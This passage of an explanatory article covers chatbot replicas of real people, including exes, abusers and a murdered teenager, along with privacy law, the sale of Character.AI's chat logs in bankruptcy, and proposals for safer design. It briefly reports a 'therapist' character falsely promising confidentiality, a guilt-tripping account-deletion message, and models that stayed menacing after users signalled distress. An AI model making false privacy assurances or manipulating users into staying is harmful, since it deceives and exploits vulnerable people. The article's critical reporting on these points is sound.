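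Federal agents also found screenshots of Florence's own My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which closely resembled a photo the professor had posted. That chatbot couldn't send anyone to her door, but it was another sign of his fixation on her. Most private personas aren't signs of fixation. However, a friend who learns that someone has built a replica of an ex has more reason to worry if that person is also watching the ex's accounts or turning up uninvited.

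#### The chatbot of Jennifer Crecente

Jennifer Crecente, an 18-year-old in Texas, was murdered by her ex-boyfriend in 2006. On 2 October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, got a Google alert about a new profile of her. As The Washington Post reported that month, a Character.AI user had made a public chatbot with her full name and yearbook photo, and several people had already talked to it.

The profile described Jennifer as a video game journalist, which she never was. Her father thought the mistake might have come from an AI-written biography, because her uncle, Brian Crecente, founded the video game news site Kotaku. The maker's purpose is unknown. Nothing suggests the maker knew Jennifer, so this is not a case of a user confronting someone.

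The case does show that a public persona can hurt the family of the person it imitates. The victim's father, who runs a charity against teen dating violence, said his pulse raced and he looked for something like a big red stop button. He was appalled that a company could host, and perhaps profit from, a chatbot of his murdered daughter without her family's permission. The chatbot's errors hardly mattered to him. A persona of a dead abuser could distress the abuser's children in the same way, whatever the abuser had done to the persona's maker.

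Character.AI deleted the chatbot after Drew Crecente emailed the company and his brother posted about it on X. This happened quickly only because Crecente had kept an alert on his late daughter's name for years. Most people would not find out about such a persona, even if its maker had published it by accident by leaving the default setting unchanged.

### The law on an ex-partner's messages

Zhang reports that Zhong, a lawyer in Guangdong, told the South China Morning Post that using an ex-partner's chat records or online posts without consent could violate personal information laws. The main such law is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Article 13, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, allows people and organizations to handle personal information only with consent or on another listed ground.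 One of those grounds covers handling, within reasonable limits, information that someone has already made public, so an ex's public posts have weaker protection than their private messages.

Article 72 limits Zhong's warning considerably, because it exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs. A user who builds a replica at home to get over a break-up could rely on this exemption. Someone who publishes the replica has a weaker claim to it, and a business has a weaker claim still. Some people in China paid someone 25 to 45 yuan (about $4 to $7) to install the ex-partner software, and an installer who also handles the chat logs is not dealing with their own family affairs. The European Union's data protection law has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activities.

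The companies involved probably can't use the exemption either. A commentary from Fudan University lists users, character creators, model developers and platform operators among those involved in storing and processing such data. If a company receives an ex-partner's messages without a legal basis, Article 47 gives the ex a right to have them deleted. If the ex suffers harm, Article 69 makes the company pay compensation unless it can prove that it wasn't at fault. But the ex can only use these rights if they know that the replica exists, and a private one leaves no trace for them to find.

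Separate laws protect a person's likeness. China's Civil Code treats a person's portrait as a personal right. In the United States the rules vary by state, and many states have a "right of publicity", which mainly covers commercial use of a name or image, so it fits a public character on a subscription platform better than a private chat. For relatives of the dead, Article 49 of the Chinese data law is more useful, since it lets next of kin ask for a dead person's information to be deleted for their own legitimate interests. In China, a father in Drew Crecente's position could invoke it instead of relying on a platform's goodwill.

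According to Ratopati's *China's Youth Use AI to Recreate Digital Versions of Ex-Partners*, the developers of the ex-partner software also limit its intended use to introspection and healing, and warn users not to harass others, spy on them or invade their privacy. They have no obvious way to enforce these limits once someone has downloaded the code.

### Who can read the user's side

The data a platform holds about the user is often more sensitive than its data about the ex-partner. Someone who confronts a persona of an abuser may describe assaults they have told nobody about, and someone venting may type threats they don't mean.

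Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Setting a character to private hides it from other users but not from the company. Chatbots can also give users false assurances of privacy, which they have no power to make binding on the company. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a "therapist" character promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

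People sometimes read chats as part of their job. Smith (2025), in *Meta合同工爆料*, relays Business Insider's interviews with four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI to improve it. The contractors saw real names, phone numbers, email addresses and explicit photos, and said that unredacted personal data turned up more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Four people can't show how common this is, but if a user pastes in an ex's full name and number, a stranger might see them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes a study of five major chatbots that examines training, human review and advertising as separate uses of a chat, so opting out of one may not stop the others.

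If a user still lives with their abuser, the abuser is the person most likely to read their chats. An abuser who can unlock the user's phone can open the app and read everything the user said to the chatbot persona, including any plans to leave. A privacy policy can't prevent this. The user would be safer talking to a domestic violence advocate from a device the abuser can't access.

#### Courts and investigators

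Investigators can obtain chats without asking the platform. In the Florence case, agents with a search warrant took his devices and found the My AI screenshots on them. In civil cases, American and British courts can generally order each side to hand over relevant documents, including saved chats. Conversations with a therapist often have legal protection that a chat with a persona lacks.

A user in a custody dispute might therefore have to explain why they wrote "I'll kill you" to a chatbot with the other parent's name. The context would help, but the chat log would still be unpleasant to read out. The persona's lines are almost worthless as evidence because the model made them up.

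Users can also damage their legal case by what they upload. *Before you press send*, from the British law firm Penningtons, warns people in divorce proceedings that sharing case documents with AI tools can compromise confidentiality and legal privilege, the rule that lets clients keep communications with their lawyer from the other side. Someone who wants a realistic rehearsal of a hearing may be tempted to paste in the ex's witness statement or their own solicitor's advice. They should ask the solicitor first, and also before deleting old chats, because destroying relevant records during a case can count against them.

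A screenshot that a respondent gave Bhat shows Character.AI warning users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared" and their memories together. This wording is especially bad for someone who is trying to stop talking to a replica of an ex.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The assets also included IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company gave to users it flagged. A user who told a persona of their father about suicidal thoughts might therefore have both that conversation and a risk score in the records for sale.

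The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when the company chose it. It offered $10 million in cash, and the proposed agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections or limit how it could use or pass on the data. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge instead made disclosure a condition of accepting the bid, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

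The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data, that state law bars the sale of personal information such as sensitive chats, and that the platform can't be transferred without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. The court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Jones wanted the court to go further and pause the sale until it knew whether the company had any right to collect the data.

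Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own announcement, puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International reports that $24.7 million of this was cash, in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the chats move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that no under-18 accounts will transfer. The sale isn't final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the states still oppose it.

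Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, though perhaps not fully. The states object to the inclusion of chats that users wrote as minors, but the company's promise covers the accounts of users under 18, so it may not protect chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16. Adults' descriptions of abuse would go to the new owner.

If a user pasted an ex-partner's messages into a character's definition, those messages would presumably transfer with the character, and nobody would tell the ex. Article 22 of the Chinese law requires a company that transfers personal information because of bankruptcy to tell the people concerned who will receive it, and the recipient needs fresh consent to use it for a new purpose. This rule would be hard to apply to an ex-partner whom the company knows only as a first name in someone else's text.

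### What the rules cover

At the time of the Crecente case, Character.AI's terms banned users from impersonating any person or entity. The company said it used blocklists to look for violations itself and also investigated reports. Yet the site also hosted imitations of Elon Musk and the rapper Nicki Minaj. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Washington Post that it wasn't right to ban something and then allow it until someone who had been hurt complained.

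Her criticism is fair for public characters, but a blocklist can't do much for private individuals, because no list can include every ex-partner and thesis adviser. Read literally, the ban would also cover a private persona that a victim makes for practice, which harms nobody and which nobody is likely to report. A better rule would strictly ban publishing personas of private individuals and allow more freedom in chats that stay private.

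Character.AI's strictest rule, introduced in 2025, bars under-18s from open-ended chat. The company called this step more conservative than its competitors' in a statement quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). The rule protects teenagers from cruel or sexual replies if the company can tell who is under 18. It also stops them from using a persona to work out what to say to a friend. No study seems to have followed what these users did after losing access, and some may have moved to platforms with fewer limits.

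China's newer rules, which took effect in July 2026, target emotional dependence. According to a University of Technology Sydney newsletter article from that month (UTS, 2026), companies must disable features that draw users into emotionally dependent relationships with chatbots, and may not encourage exclusive virtual relationships or withdrawal from real ones. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes an earlier draft that would also have required separate consent before companies trained models on users' chats, and would have barred services that simulate relatives for elderly users.

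These rules could apply to a commercial replica of an ex that tells the user every night how much it misses them. They would help someone whose persona of an abuser is cruel less, because they address dependence, which is a different harm. They also apply to companies, so they may not cover a replica that a user builds with free software unless the provider of the underlying model is required to intervene.

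### Proposals for safer design

Bhat proposes several changes to roleplay platforms, each tied to a harm, but tested none of them. Characters would regularly check that the user still wants to continue and would point out differences in power. The platform would interrupt the story with reminders that the character is a language model, or offer a private journal. It would also check users' ages, pass conversations about self-harm or sexual trauma to crisis services, and show who wrote each character. Bhat also suggests film-style ratings for a character's intensity and limits on session length.

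| Proposal | Harm it targets | Has anyone tested it? | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity ratings | Cruelty or violence that takes the user by surprise | No test found | The model can add cruelty that the description doesn't mention. |
| Reflection prompts and breaks in the story | Losing sight of the fact that the character is fictional | Not by Bhat. The closest evidence is Cheng and colleagues' comparison of replies attributed to an AI or a person. | A reminder that it is an AI may change little. |
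| Consent checks | Scenes that turn coercive or go on after the user wants to stop | Not by Bhat. Ghate and colleagues found that some models stayed menacing after a player signalled a need for safety. | The model has to act on the answer. |
| Session limits | Compulsive use and rumination | Not separately. The overit app has a turn limit, but its trial tested the whole app. | The user can start again, or may be cut off while upset. |
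| Age checks | Sexual or violent content reaching children | Not by Bhat | They can require users to hand over more personal data. |
| Naming the character's author | Trusting a character without knowing who made it | Not by Bhat | A username says little about the author's motives. |

Consent checks seem the most urgent of these for personas of abusers, but they shouldn't depend on the persona. If the model is playing someone who ignores the word "no", respecting that word goes against its instructions. A stop button that the app controls would end the scene whatever the model was about to write. The app could then ask whether the user is safe and wants to talk to someone.

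Reflection prompts might also work better with different wording. The woman arguing with her ex's replica already knows it is software. Asking "Has anything changed since the last time you had this conversation?" would address rumination more directly, and researchers could easily test the question by showing it to half of an app's users.

All of these proposals protect the user, and "consent" in them means the user's consent. To protect the person imitated, a platform could keep any character built from uploaded messages private by default, and ask anyone who tries to publish it whether it depicts a real private individual. Florence would have lied, but a user who had only overlooked the privacy setting could change it before strangers talked to a chatbot of their ex.
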